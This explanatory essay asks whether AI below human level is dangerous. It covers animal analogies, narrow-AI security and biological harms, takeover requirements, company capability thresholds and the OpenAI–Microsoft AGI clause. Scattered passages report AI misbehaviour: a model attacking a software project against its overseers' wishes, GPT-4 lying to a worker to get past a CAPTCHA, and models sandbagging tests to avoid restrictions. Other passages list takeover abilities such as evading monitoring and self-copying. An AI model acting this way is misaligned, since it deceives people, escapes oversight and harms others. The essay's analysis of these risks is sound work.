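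The weight a forecaster should give to comparisons with lizards, cats and squirrels depends on the event being forecast. A machine without a cat's balance and grasp of its surroundings is far from being able to automate all labour, even if it can prove many theorems. Strong AI doesn't need a body, so a cat's memory of where it got hurt last week is a much more relevant comparison than its ability to land on its feet.

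## Does only human-grade AI pose serious risk?

Criminals, soldiers and careless companies can do serious damage with AI that is well below human level in most respects. Comparing such an AI to a cat, which poses no threat to civilisation, is therefore misleading about most kinds of harm. The comparison has some force against the idea that a weak AI could seize power by itself, since humans dominate the planet and cats do not.

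### The argument from human dominance

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans control the fate of other species because humans have general intelligence.
2. No animal with less than human intelligence threatens civilisation.
3. Therefore, no AI with less than human intelligence threatens civilisation either.

In *AI risk*, Stuart Armstrong, whose study of AI forecasts with Kaj Sotala was part of Brooks's case, compares humans with chimpanzees. He writes that the human brain is "not much bigger" than a chimpanzee's, although it is about three times the size. He points out that there are only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, with basic wooden tools, while there are several billion humans, with heavy industry and nuclear weapons. Many other species now survive only if people decide to preserve them. Armstrong asks whether an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees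 would dominate us just as thoroughly.

His warning is about AI that is more intelligent than people, and he doesn't conclude from it that weaker AI is safe. That conclusion wouldn't follow, because even if great intelligence is enough to give a species power over others, less intelligent systems may still do great harm.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) comes close to adding that step. The commentary accepts that narrow systems can carry out badly specified tasks in unwanted ways. In one computer race, developers rewarded an agent for collecting points, and it circled to collect them instead of finishing. But the commentary maintains that even dire consequences of such failures are "limited in scope" because the systems are narrow, and that only generally intelligent or superintelligent systems escape this limit.

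The Brookings commentary classifies GPT-4 and two Claude models as narrow systems, though they are broad but uneven by the definitions used here. A more serious difficulty is that a narrow task can have wide consequences. A program that could only find flaws in one piece of software would be as narrow as a chess engine. If most of the world's websites ran that software, the program's owner could do a lot of damage.

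### Chimpanzees and leopards

Armstrong compares just one pair of species. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, looks for others. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than the leopards they live alongside, but they don't reshape the forest to suit themselves, and leopards sometimes kill them. The most intelligent animal in a region doesn't generally control everything else that lives there. The essay disclaims expertise in animal behaviour, but its point is good. If intelligence reliably brought dominance, we should see smaller versions of human dominance throughout nature.

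Humans seem instead to have crossed a threshold that no other animal has reached. Several readers of the essay suggest that the threshold was the ability to accumulate knowledge over many generations. Our species is about 200,000 years old and began farming about 12,000 years ago, so for 94% of its history it had no farms, cities or writing. One reader quotes the writer David Chapman, who claims that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Another replies that this underestimates hunter-gatherers, who already depended on skills that each generation had to teach the next, such as cooking and grinding food. Either way, human power has grown enormously since farming began, and increases in individual intelligence are unlikely to explain it.

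Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee victory in a particular contest, either. Another reader brings up the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price devised in 1973 to explain why animals often back down instead of fighting to the death. Two animals meet over food worth *V*. A "hawk" fights until it wins the food or is injured and loses *C*, while a "dove" gives way to hawks and splits the food with other doves. If *C* is larger than *V*, hawks do well when they are rare and badly when they are common, so the share of hawks settles at *V* ÷ *C*. If *V* is 4 and *C* is 10, that share is 40%.

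In this kind of contest, being unable to change one's mind can help, because a clever opponent who knows this will back down. The reader's example is the Cold War proposal to put nuclear weapons on automatic alert, so that an enemy could be sure of retaliation. Such a system could be extremely simple and still threaten civilisation if its sensors gave a false alarm.

The premise about animals also leaves out a lot of harm. Mosquitoes kill hundreds of thousands of people a year by spreading malaria. The bacterium behind the Black Death, which has no brain, killed perhaps a third of the people in Europe. The premise can still be defended because European civilisation survived, but a risk can be serious without ending civilisation.

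### What apes and toddlers can do

If culture explains most of human power, young children might be no better than apes at practical problems but much better at learning from other people. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction with 16 tasks that took each participant three to five hours in total. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward when its container moved, or using a stick to reach a reward. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, or working out what a person was trying and failing to do.

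| Group | Number tested | Correct on physical tasks | Correct on social tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged two and a half | 105 | About 68% | About 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | About 68% | 33% to 36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | About 59% | 33% to 36% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall, though they should have if larger brains simply made humans better at everything. The chimpanzees were better at using the stick, while the children were better at judging causes before they acted. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that human children have a special talent for learning from others, which lets them absorb the skills and knowledge of their group. They expect a child who grew up outside any human culture to develop few of the mental abilities that we think of as distinctively human.

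The experiment is good evidence about toddlers but weaker evidence about what makes adults powerful. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them and had been using language for about a year. Humans ran all the tests, which may have given the children an advantage on the social tasks, since the apes had to read the gestures of another species.

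Later studies raise doubts about the tasks. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave them to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that the monkeys did about as well as apes. Ravens did too, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Either these animals differ less in intelligence than people assume, or the tasks don't measure the differences well. Chimpanzees may also understand others better than their scores imply. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards where someone would search for an object, even though the chimpanzees knew it was no longer there.

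The importance of culture makes Armstrong's warning less certain, because an AI with a better mind than ours might not gain power in proportion. But it doesn't mean that AI below human level must be safe. If people became powerful by sharing knowledge and tools and working in large numbers, a machine might do the same without being as intelligent as any one person. Language models have already absorbed much of what people have written, which no ape can do.

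### Copies, speed and networks

Armstrong lists further advantages that an AI would have over any animal. It could copy itself many times, train each copy for a different job and connect the copies into what he calls a "super-committee". It could also work at a computer's speed. *The Problem* notes that modern transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. That figure is a poor guide to how fast an AI thinks, because a model may need billions of operations to produce a single word. In METR's tests, AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, which is a much smaller but still useful advantage.

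Copying an AI matters most when one success is enough. Suppose an AI agent has only a 1% chance of finding a way into a company's network. If 100 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 copies, it is more than 99%. Real copies would do worse because they share blind spots and would often fail in the same way. A burglar who succeeded 1% of the time would soon be caught, but an AI that fails at nearly every attempt could still be a serious threat if it can keep trying at little expense or risk.

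People also give AI access that no animal has. They connect it to the internet and give it passwords, bank accounts and control of machines, because it would be much less useful without them. Nobody gives chimpanzees this access, which is a large part of why they are not a threat. A chimpanzee loose in the control room of a power station would be dangerous even if it were no more intelligent than other chimpanzees.

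### Which risks need strong AI?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent review of the evidence, and was written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. To see where strong AI matters, we can divide them slightly differently and ask which of strong AI's three conditions each risk requires.

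| Risk | Must the AI be general? | Must it be self-motivated? | Must it be human-level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | No | No, since the user supplies the aim | Only at the harmful task, if at all |
| Accident | No | No | No |
| Many systems acting together | No | No, but they must act without waiting for approval | No |
| Loss of control during one task | Only partly | Yes | Only at a few skills |
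| Takeover by an AI | Probably | Yes | Probably, at many skills |

Accidents show most clearly that narrow systems can cause serious harm. Knight Capital's faulty trading program was narrow and had no aims of its own. It did damage because it was connected to the stock market and traded quickly.

Systems can also cause harm together even when each one does what its owner asked. Suppose one online shop programs its software to charge 30% more than a rival for a certain book, and the rival's software undercuts the first shop by 1%. If both update their prices daily, the price rises 28.7% a day (1.3 × 0.99 = 1.287), and a $20 book costs nearly $39,000 after 30 days. An overpriced book does little harm, but programs that trade shares or buy electricity could set off the same kind of spiral before anyone noticed. Bengio and colleagues add that when several AI agents interact, it may be hard to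 establish how a failure occurred, and therefore who is liable.

Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project was a loss of control within a single task. The model acted against its overseers' wishes and pursued its own subgoals. The attack didn't require human-level ability at everything, only the ability to write malicious code and invent believable identities, and the model was nearly good enough at both.

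Bengio and colleagues also describe a slower process, passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer oversee it properly. Narrow systems may contribute to this. In a clinical study, clinicians who had used AI to help with diagnosis for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. That is a single study of one skill, and patients may still have been better off overall if the AI detected tumours that the clinicians would have missed.

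### Software flaws

The best-documented harm from AI below human level involves computer security. The programming language PHP runs up to 70% of the world's websites, according to CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug*. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that were more than a decade old. Security researchers had used AI to work out how attackers could exploit them.

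People disagree about how much credit or blame AI deserves. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. But *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of PHP maintainers already knew about a bug involved. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers found several bugs in 2024, but they stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. A team at the security firm Calif later used AI to help turn them into working attacks. If that is right, AI's contribution was less impressive than discovering the bugs, but it may be more worrying. Software projects have long lists of known bugs left unfixed because they seem harmless, and AI could make some of them dangerous.

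The amount of damage is also in dispute. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and mass activity to soon after their release. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that hackers with links to China compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government. Whittaker nevertheless concluded at the end of the month that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been an overreaction. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others had limited access to their sites as a precaution, so it is hard to tell whether the threat was smaller than feared or the precautions worked.

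A case from July 2026 shows how quickly attackers can now move. Adam Kues, a researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber, found a way for a stranger to run code on an ordinary WordPress site, and Calif's *The WordPress Chain Massacre* credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping him. Working examples of the attack circulated within hours of the fix, and real attacks followed in less than two days. Calif then used an OpenAI coding agent to extend the attack to let an intruder take over the whole server. The agent did this in under an hour, and Calif estimates that a skilled operator would usually need a few weeks.

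In both cases, researchers used AI to find weaknesses so that others could fix them, which means AI also helped defenders. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in one competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but they are uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. A company that installs fixes within a day may well end up safer than before, while one that takes a month will probably be worse off. Arghire notes that many servers still run outdated versions of PHP.

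None of this required strong AI. People chose the targets and decided what to do with the results. The models had broad abilities, but a system that could only find and exploit flaws would have been just as useful to an attacker.

### Biological design tools

Some narrow AI systems predict the shapes of proteins or design new ones, which helps scientists develop medicines. (Bengio and colleagues count certain protein models as "general-purpose" because scientists can adapt them to several tasks, but the models' range is tiny compared with a person's.) The same abilities could help someone make a disease or toxin more dangerous. In a short summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that shares the report's title, Fattahi (2026) reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse.

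That percentage counts tools that someone could misuse. It doesn't measure how likely anyone is to misuse them or how much they would help. Someone with a design for a weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to make it, and might fail at any stage. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* explains that such barriers are a major reason for doubt about how much AI increases the real-world risk.

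Chatbots could lower some of those barriers, since they can give laboratory instructions and help when an experiment goes wrong. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A specialised design tool would probably be more useful to a trained biologist than to a novice. The two kinds of system could therefore increase the danger in different ways, and neither would have to be strong AI.

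The claim that narrow systems cause only limited harm is hardest to defend for infectious diseases designed with their help. Once someone releases such a disease, it spreads by itself, however narrow the software was.

### AI-assisted targeting

Armed forces use AI to search images and other intelligence and suggest targets. A system that only does this can be narrow and well below human level at understanding a war, but its mistakes can still kill people. It doesn't need to choose its own aims, because commanders have already chosen them.

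The main dispute is about how much the human who approves each target decides. Suppose ten officers work twelve hours a day checking a system's suggestions. If it suggests 600 targets a day, they can spend 12 minutes on each. If it suggests 6,000, they have 72 seconds. A person formally approves every target in both cases, but in 72 seconds an officer can do little more than accept the system's suggestion.

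People tend to trust machines too much. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its errors when correcting took more effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Labelling data is dull and has low stakes, so officers deciding whom to kill may be more careful, but they may also be tired, under pressure and short of time.

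Supporters of these systems can reply that people also choose wrong targets, and that software might reduce mistakes by checking more information. Settling this would require comparing error rates with and without AI, but armies rarely publish those figures. Responsibility is also hard to assign. When an attack hits the wrong building, the cause may be the software, an out-of-date map or an officer who ignored a warning, and the people responsible for each have reason to blame the others. The argument from human dominance doesn't apply to these failures, since they can all happen with software far less intelligent than a person.

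### Why a takeover may need more

The claim that only human-grade AI is dangerous is much more plausible when the danger is AI taking over from people. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for a similar scenario, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

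An AI would probably need to combine many abilities over a long period while people tried to stop it. Bengio and colleagues' list includes making and carrying out long plans, deceiving and persuading people, recognising tests, avoiding monitoring, and copying itself to other computers. In the evidence up to late 2025, models showed simple versions of some of these abilities in laboratories, but usually failed in basic ways or got caught. For example, early 2025 models did well in tests of obtaining computing power but were less consistent at the other steps needed to replicate themselves. Models could not reliably pass cloud companies' identity checks.

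A takeover is much harder than breaking into a computer because the AI must succeed at many steps in a row, not just find one weakness. If a takeover requires 50 steps and an AI has a 95% chance of success at each, its chance of completing them all is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. But this result depends heavily on whether people notice the failures. If the AI can retry each failed step once without being noticed, with the same chance of success, its chance at each step rises to 99.75% and its overall chance to about 88%.

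Some of the most pessimistic writers also have highly capable AI in mind. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* is about "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the kind of general ability that lets human brains do both astrophysics and abstract mathematics. A system that could only write malicious code, or only design proteins, would fall well short of that. Someone can therefore take the danger of a takeover very seriously and still agree that a takeover requires broad, sustained competence at roughly human level or above.

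### What jagged ability does to this defence

A defence based on human-level ability works best if AI reaches that level in everything at about the same time. AI would then be too weak to take over for a long period, until a recognisable point at which it might not be. Jagged ability removes that point. By late 2026, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis but might still have trouble organising a child's birthday party. We can't judge whether such a system is safe by asking whether it is above or below human level. It is more useful to ask which abilities a particular kind of harm requires and whether the system has them.

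An AI's weaknesses offer some protection. An AI that loses track of long projects can't carry out a long plan to seize power, even if it is brilliant at mathematics. But it may be able to get someone else to do what it can't. In an early test, researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person to get it past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines. As Brookings recounts, GPT-4 pretended to have a vision impairment, though nobody had told it to lie, and a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit solved the puzzle. An AI could fill other gaps with specialised software or with help from people who shared its aims.

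Evidence that AI systems are weak also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a severe loss of control, based on evidence published before December 2025. At that time, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The following spring, METR measured a model that succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person just over three hours. That is still very far from being able to take over the world, but the best models of late 2026 are newer than the systems Bengio and colleagues assessed, and someone would need to repeat the tests to know whether the conclusion still holds.

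Tests can also miss an ability. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes the problem worse. It is therefore risky to treat one ability that a model seems to lack as the main safeguard.

Developers and their customers have more direct control over what an AI can reach. Bengio and colleagues say the danger depends partly on how important the systems it works with are, what resources it can use, and what it has permission to do. A moderately capable agent that runs part of an electricity grid could do more harm than a brilliant one that can only answer questions. Sarma and colleagues similarly want safety measures to depend on whether new abilities change existing risks, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.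 Such changes can happen long before AI matches people at everything.

An important ability may also stay below human level only briefly. According to *The Problem*, AI took about a year to go from never having won a Go match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Machines could practise Go millions of times because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. They will probably improve more slowly at persuading people or managing a long project. But if the last weakness preventing a takeover disappeared as quickly as AI's weakness at Go did, anyone relying on it would have about a year to put other safeguards in place.

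## Which definition should a forecast or a policy use?

Different harms require different abilities, so people can't all use one definition of AGI to decide when to act. A company whose models might write malware needs to know when that ability first appears. A ministry that retrains workers needs to know when employers will start to replace them. These events could be years apart, and neither requires strong AI. The best target for a forecast therefore depends on the decision it will inform. OpenAI and Microsoft once made rights and payments worth billions of dollars depend on the word "AGI", and they later replaced it with fixed dates.

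### Three stages

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that forecasters often treat as one. A capability exists as soon as one AI system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when companies put that capability into widely used products and working routines. Society starts to change when the effects become measurable in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries.

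Suppose an AI researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Sarma and colleagues point out that they may both be right, because researchers usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast changes in the economy. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. A similar delay after 2030 would put the effects of AGI between 2050 and 2070. An economist who expects them from 2045 is therefore assuming that AI will spread faster than electricity did.

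AI may well spread faster, since companies can deliver software over the internet. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But a firm can give every employee a chatbot without changing how it handles orders or whom it hires. The researcher and the economist might also disagree about the technology itself. If the economist chose 2045 because AGI seemed unlikely before 2040, the three stages don't reconcile their forecasts.

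Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it. Officials can base labour and education policy on changes they observe in the economy. This works for a retraining course that a government can set up in a few months, but less well for a four-year degree, whose students need to know what employers will want when they graduate.

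The decision also determines which part of a forecast matters. Suppose a company can buy a safeguard for $10 million, and would lose $500 million if a dangerous capability arrived while it had no safeguard. The safeguard is worth buying once the chance of needing it exceeds 2% (10 ÷ 500). The company should therefore look at the date by which the capability has a 2% chance of arriving, which could be many years before the median. A pension fund that loses about as much by acting too early as by acting too late has more reason to use the median.

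### Advice in a simulated crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a war game called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the US president during a fictional crisis. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then asked for government support after crossing a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

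The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed the first country to reach it would gain an important advantage wanted an aggressive response that bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

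These exercises can't show how much of the difference came from the definition. Definitions weren't assigned at random, so a participant who already feared falling behind China may have preferred one that made AGI sound decisive. A better test would give each half of the participants a different written definition. In one uncomfortably realistic detail from the second part of the scenario, the company that announced AGI was also asking for help, so officials had to judge a technical claim from someone who stood to gain from it.

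### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI companies' safety rules can apply before anyone declares AGI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while one with "Critical" capability could open new routes.

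The safeguards a model needs depend on the danger. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High capability in biology needs tighter security, as well as safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity probably also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour if OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only the security measures.

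Anthropic adopted a similar scheme in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company matched levels of capability with protections. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. GovAI adds that such company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

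Specific thresholds can give an earlier warning than waiting for AGI, because a system might help someone make a biological weapon and still be unable to run an office. They also help a company decide whether to block questions about viruses or guard its computers more closely, which it can't decide just from knowing that a model is "AGI". People who disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI can still run the same cybersecurity test and discuss the result.

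OpenAI may have reached such a threshold in 2026. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, but after further tests and advice from experts, it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. Taking precautions despite that uncertainty makes sense if missing a danger would do far more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard. But a threshold is only useful if the company has decided in advance what to do when a model crosses it, and in 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability.

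A list of dangers also leaves things out. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. When it updated the framework, it was still developing tests for long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). A model might stay below every threshold and still be dangerous because it is fairly good at hacking, persuading people and carrying out long plans. Someone who asked how close the model was to strong AI would be more likely to notice that combination.

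Capability thresholds are also a poor guide to how a model will behave. In the British institute's simulated scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 often attacked outsiders, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, almost never did. Mythos 5.1 is presumably at least as good at hacking, so a test of hacking ability would not have shown that it was much less likely to attack in those scenarios.

Anthropic has since made its capability levels less central. Anthropic (2026) released a third version of its policy in February. The main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, cover recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, and an appendix contains notes on the old safety levels. A risk report can consider combinations of abilities and how a model behaves, but it also leaves more to the judgement of its writers, who may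 be under pressure to release the model. The policy provides for external reviewers, which should help if they get enough time and access.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft tried the opposite approach and made AGI itself the trigger. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) begins with OpenAI's 2019 announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" but doesn't explain how to measure "most".

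In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test. Under that test, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

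The reported test was harder to check than a sum of money suggests, because it was whether the systems had the *ability* to generate that sum. Someone would have had to estimate future profits, which depend on much more than how capable the AI is. If a rival sold an equally good system at cost, OpenAI might never earn $100 billion, even though its AI would be no less intelligent. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so it might have built a machine that could do nearly any job years before the machine counted as AGI under the contract.

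OpenAI and Microsoft also had opposite interests in when AGI was declared. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was said to be worried about a premature announcement. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement of AGI by OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The revenue-sharing agreement would also last until the panel verified AGI.

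Suppose a company with revenue of $50 billion a year owes another company 20% of that revenue until a panel decides that AGI has arrived. If the panel decided a year earlier, the first company would save $10 billion. Using a panel makes a self-serving announcement less likely to succeed, but it doesn't remove the incentive to argue over what the definition means or who should sit on the panel.

The October agreement also set thresholds on computing power, which would apply to the resulting models if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it. Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence, but Sarma and colleagues consider such thresholds crude because the same amount of computation can produce systems of very different ability. Developers can also design their systems to stay just below the limit.

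In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their definition of AGI and their process for recognising it had not changed. They have since replaced the arrangement. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and the payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue.

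OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison concluded from the new wording that the clause was dead. Greg Brockman confirmed this in September, when he told reporters that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a concept for the company's mission, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu.

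The dates will be much easier to enforce than the original clause, but they don't serve its apparent purpose. Huxiu's article interprets the clause as a safeguard for OpenAI's mission, meant to prevent a technology important enough to benefit all of humanity from remaining one company's commercial property. Microsoft will now keep its licence through 2032, however powerful OpenAI's models become.

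### Should people stop saying "AGI"?

The contract is an example of the "illusion of consensus" that Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues warned about in 2025, when they urged researchers to stop treating AGI as their field's "north-star" goal. Two companies could sign an agreement about AGI with very different ideas of what counts as AGI. People within one company can also disagree. Huxiu reports that within about ten days, Sam Altman told *Time* magazine that OpenAI wasn't quite at AGI, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it was 80% of the way there, and Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

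A vague goal can also protect the people who promote it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI attract money because they are grand, distant and nearly impossible to check. If a company promises a drug that lowers blood pressure by ten points, investors can see whether it fails, but a company that promises AGI can revise the date or the definition and keep raising money.

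If a promise of AGI doesn't define the term, that is a strong reason to distrust the promise but a weaker reason to doubt the technology. Belsunces Gonçalves also calls AGI a technically infeasible fiction, but a vague promise doesn't prove that AGI is infeasible. AI has advanced a great deal since 2025 on tests that researchers set beforehand. Forecasters can also make predictions about AGI checkable by writing down criteria, as Metaculus has done.

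Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason to pay less attention to AGI. In their view, as cited by Sarma and colleagues, even very capable AI may change the economy slowly because of regulation, the limits of robotics and the cost of reorganising firms. If so, a government would learn little from the announcement of AGI about when unemployment might rise. The announcement would still matter for security, since an attacker wouldn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt the technology.

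Dropping the term "AGI" wouldn't settle much by itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids it and speaks of "powerful AI", which also needs a definition. The companies that say they are trying to build AGI would carry on with the same work under another name. Researchers would still have to explain the old term when they compare AGI forecasts from different years to see how expectations have changed since 2020.

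The confusion may also be a sign of progress. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute has pointed out that a target like AGI looks clear from a distance and blurs as we approach it. A forest likewise has a sharp edge when seen from an aeroplane, but someone walking towards it passes bushes, then scattered trees, and can't say exactly where it began. When machines could do hardly anything people do, nobody had to decide whether AGI required a good memory or the ability to organise a wedding. Those questions matter now because some machines have many of the required abilities and lack others.

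Irving's point answers an argument in Huxiu's article, which takes the disagreement over Astra as evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, on the grounds that its arrival should have ended the dispute. But disagreement is poor evidence either way, because the boundary is blurred and people could go on disputing whether a machine counts as AGI even if most of them would have agreed ten years earlier that it did.

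"AGI" therefore seems worth keeping as a loose name for a subject, just as "middle age" is useful even though nobody can name the day it starts. But it is a bad term to use in a contract, a law or a forecasting question without further conditions.

### Six questions to ask about a forecast

Before comparing two dates, a reader can ask the following questions about each forecast:

1. Breadth: which tasks must the AI be able to do, and do they include physical work?
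2. Autonomy: must it choose its own subgoals, and for how long must it work alone?
3. Level: must it match an average adult, a working professional or the best expert?
4. Reliability: how often must it succeed?
5. Cost: may it cost more than a person doing the same work?
6. Stage: must the capability exist, be in wide use or have changed society?

METR uses "AGI" only for AI that "automates" nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including difficult projects that take months. This definition specifies breadth, level and much of what matters about autonomy. It doesn't specify cost or reliability, and "automates" could mean either that AI can do the work or that employers already use it.

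People who agree on a warning sign can easily overlook the reliability it requires. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect AGI to be far off should reconsider when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours at 50% reliability but only 70 minutes at 80%. If both figures double every four months, Astra's successors will be able to complete a two-week (80-hour) project in about 11 months at 50% reliability and about 24 months at 80%. Two officials using the same warning sign but different reliability standards could therefore raise the alarm about 13 months apart.

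The questions also help compare two well-known forecasts. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus users in early 2026 gave a median date of about 2033 for AGI, and researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. The Metaculus date has since moved to November 2030, but its criteria have not changed.

| Question | Metaculus, general AI | AI Impacts survey, HLMI |
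|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Four tests, including assembling a model car | Every task |
| Autonomy | Follows instructions; no long independent project | Works unaided, perhaps as many separate machines |
| Level | Set separately for each test | Better than human workers |
| Reliability | Fixed pass marks, such as 90% of programming problems | Not specified |
| Cost | No limit | Cheaper than human workers |
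| Stage | Capability, shown publicly or credibly reported | Capability, whether or not anyone adopts it |

The survey's target is much harder to reach because machines must do every task better and more cheaply than people, so one person could believe both dates. A single system might pass the four tests in 2033, and machines might then take until 2047 to meet the survey's standard on every remaining task. Sarma and colleagues note that a forecasting site has to choose criteria that someone can check, which tends to make its target narrower and its dates earlier.

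But compatible dates don't prove that the definitions caused the 14-year gap. The researchers answered in October 2023, and their median was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. If they answered again now, they might give a date close to the one on Metaculus, even for the harder target. The two forecasts also come from different people, and groups who used the Metaculus criteria in different years have disagreed by about two decades.

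Neither forecast would be much use to the ministry that retrains workers, because both predict what machines will be able to do. A forecast of how many call-centre jobs employers will have cut by 2030 would be more useful. A security agency would also need a narrower forecast, such as when a model will first be able to break into a well-defended network without help.
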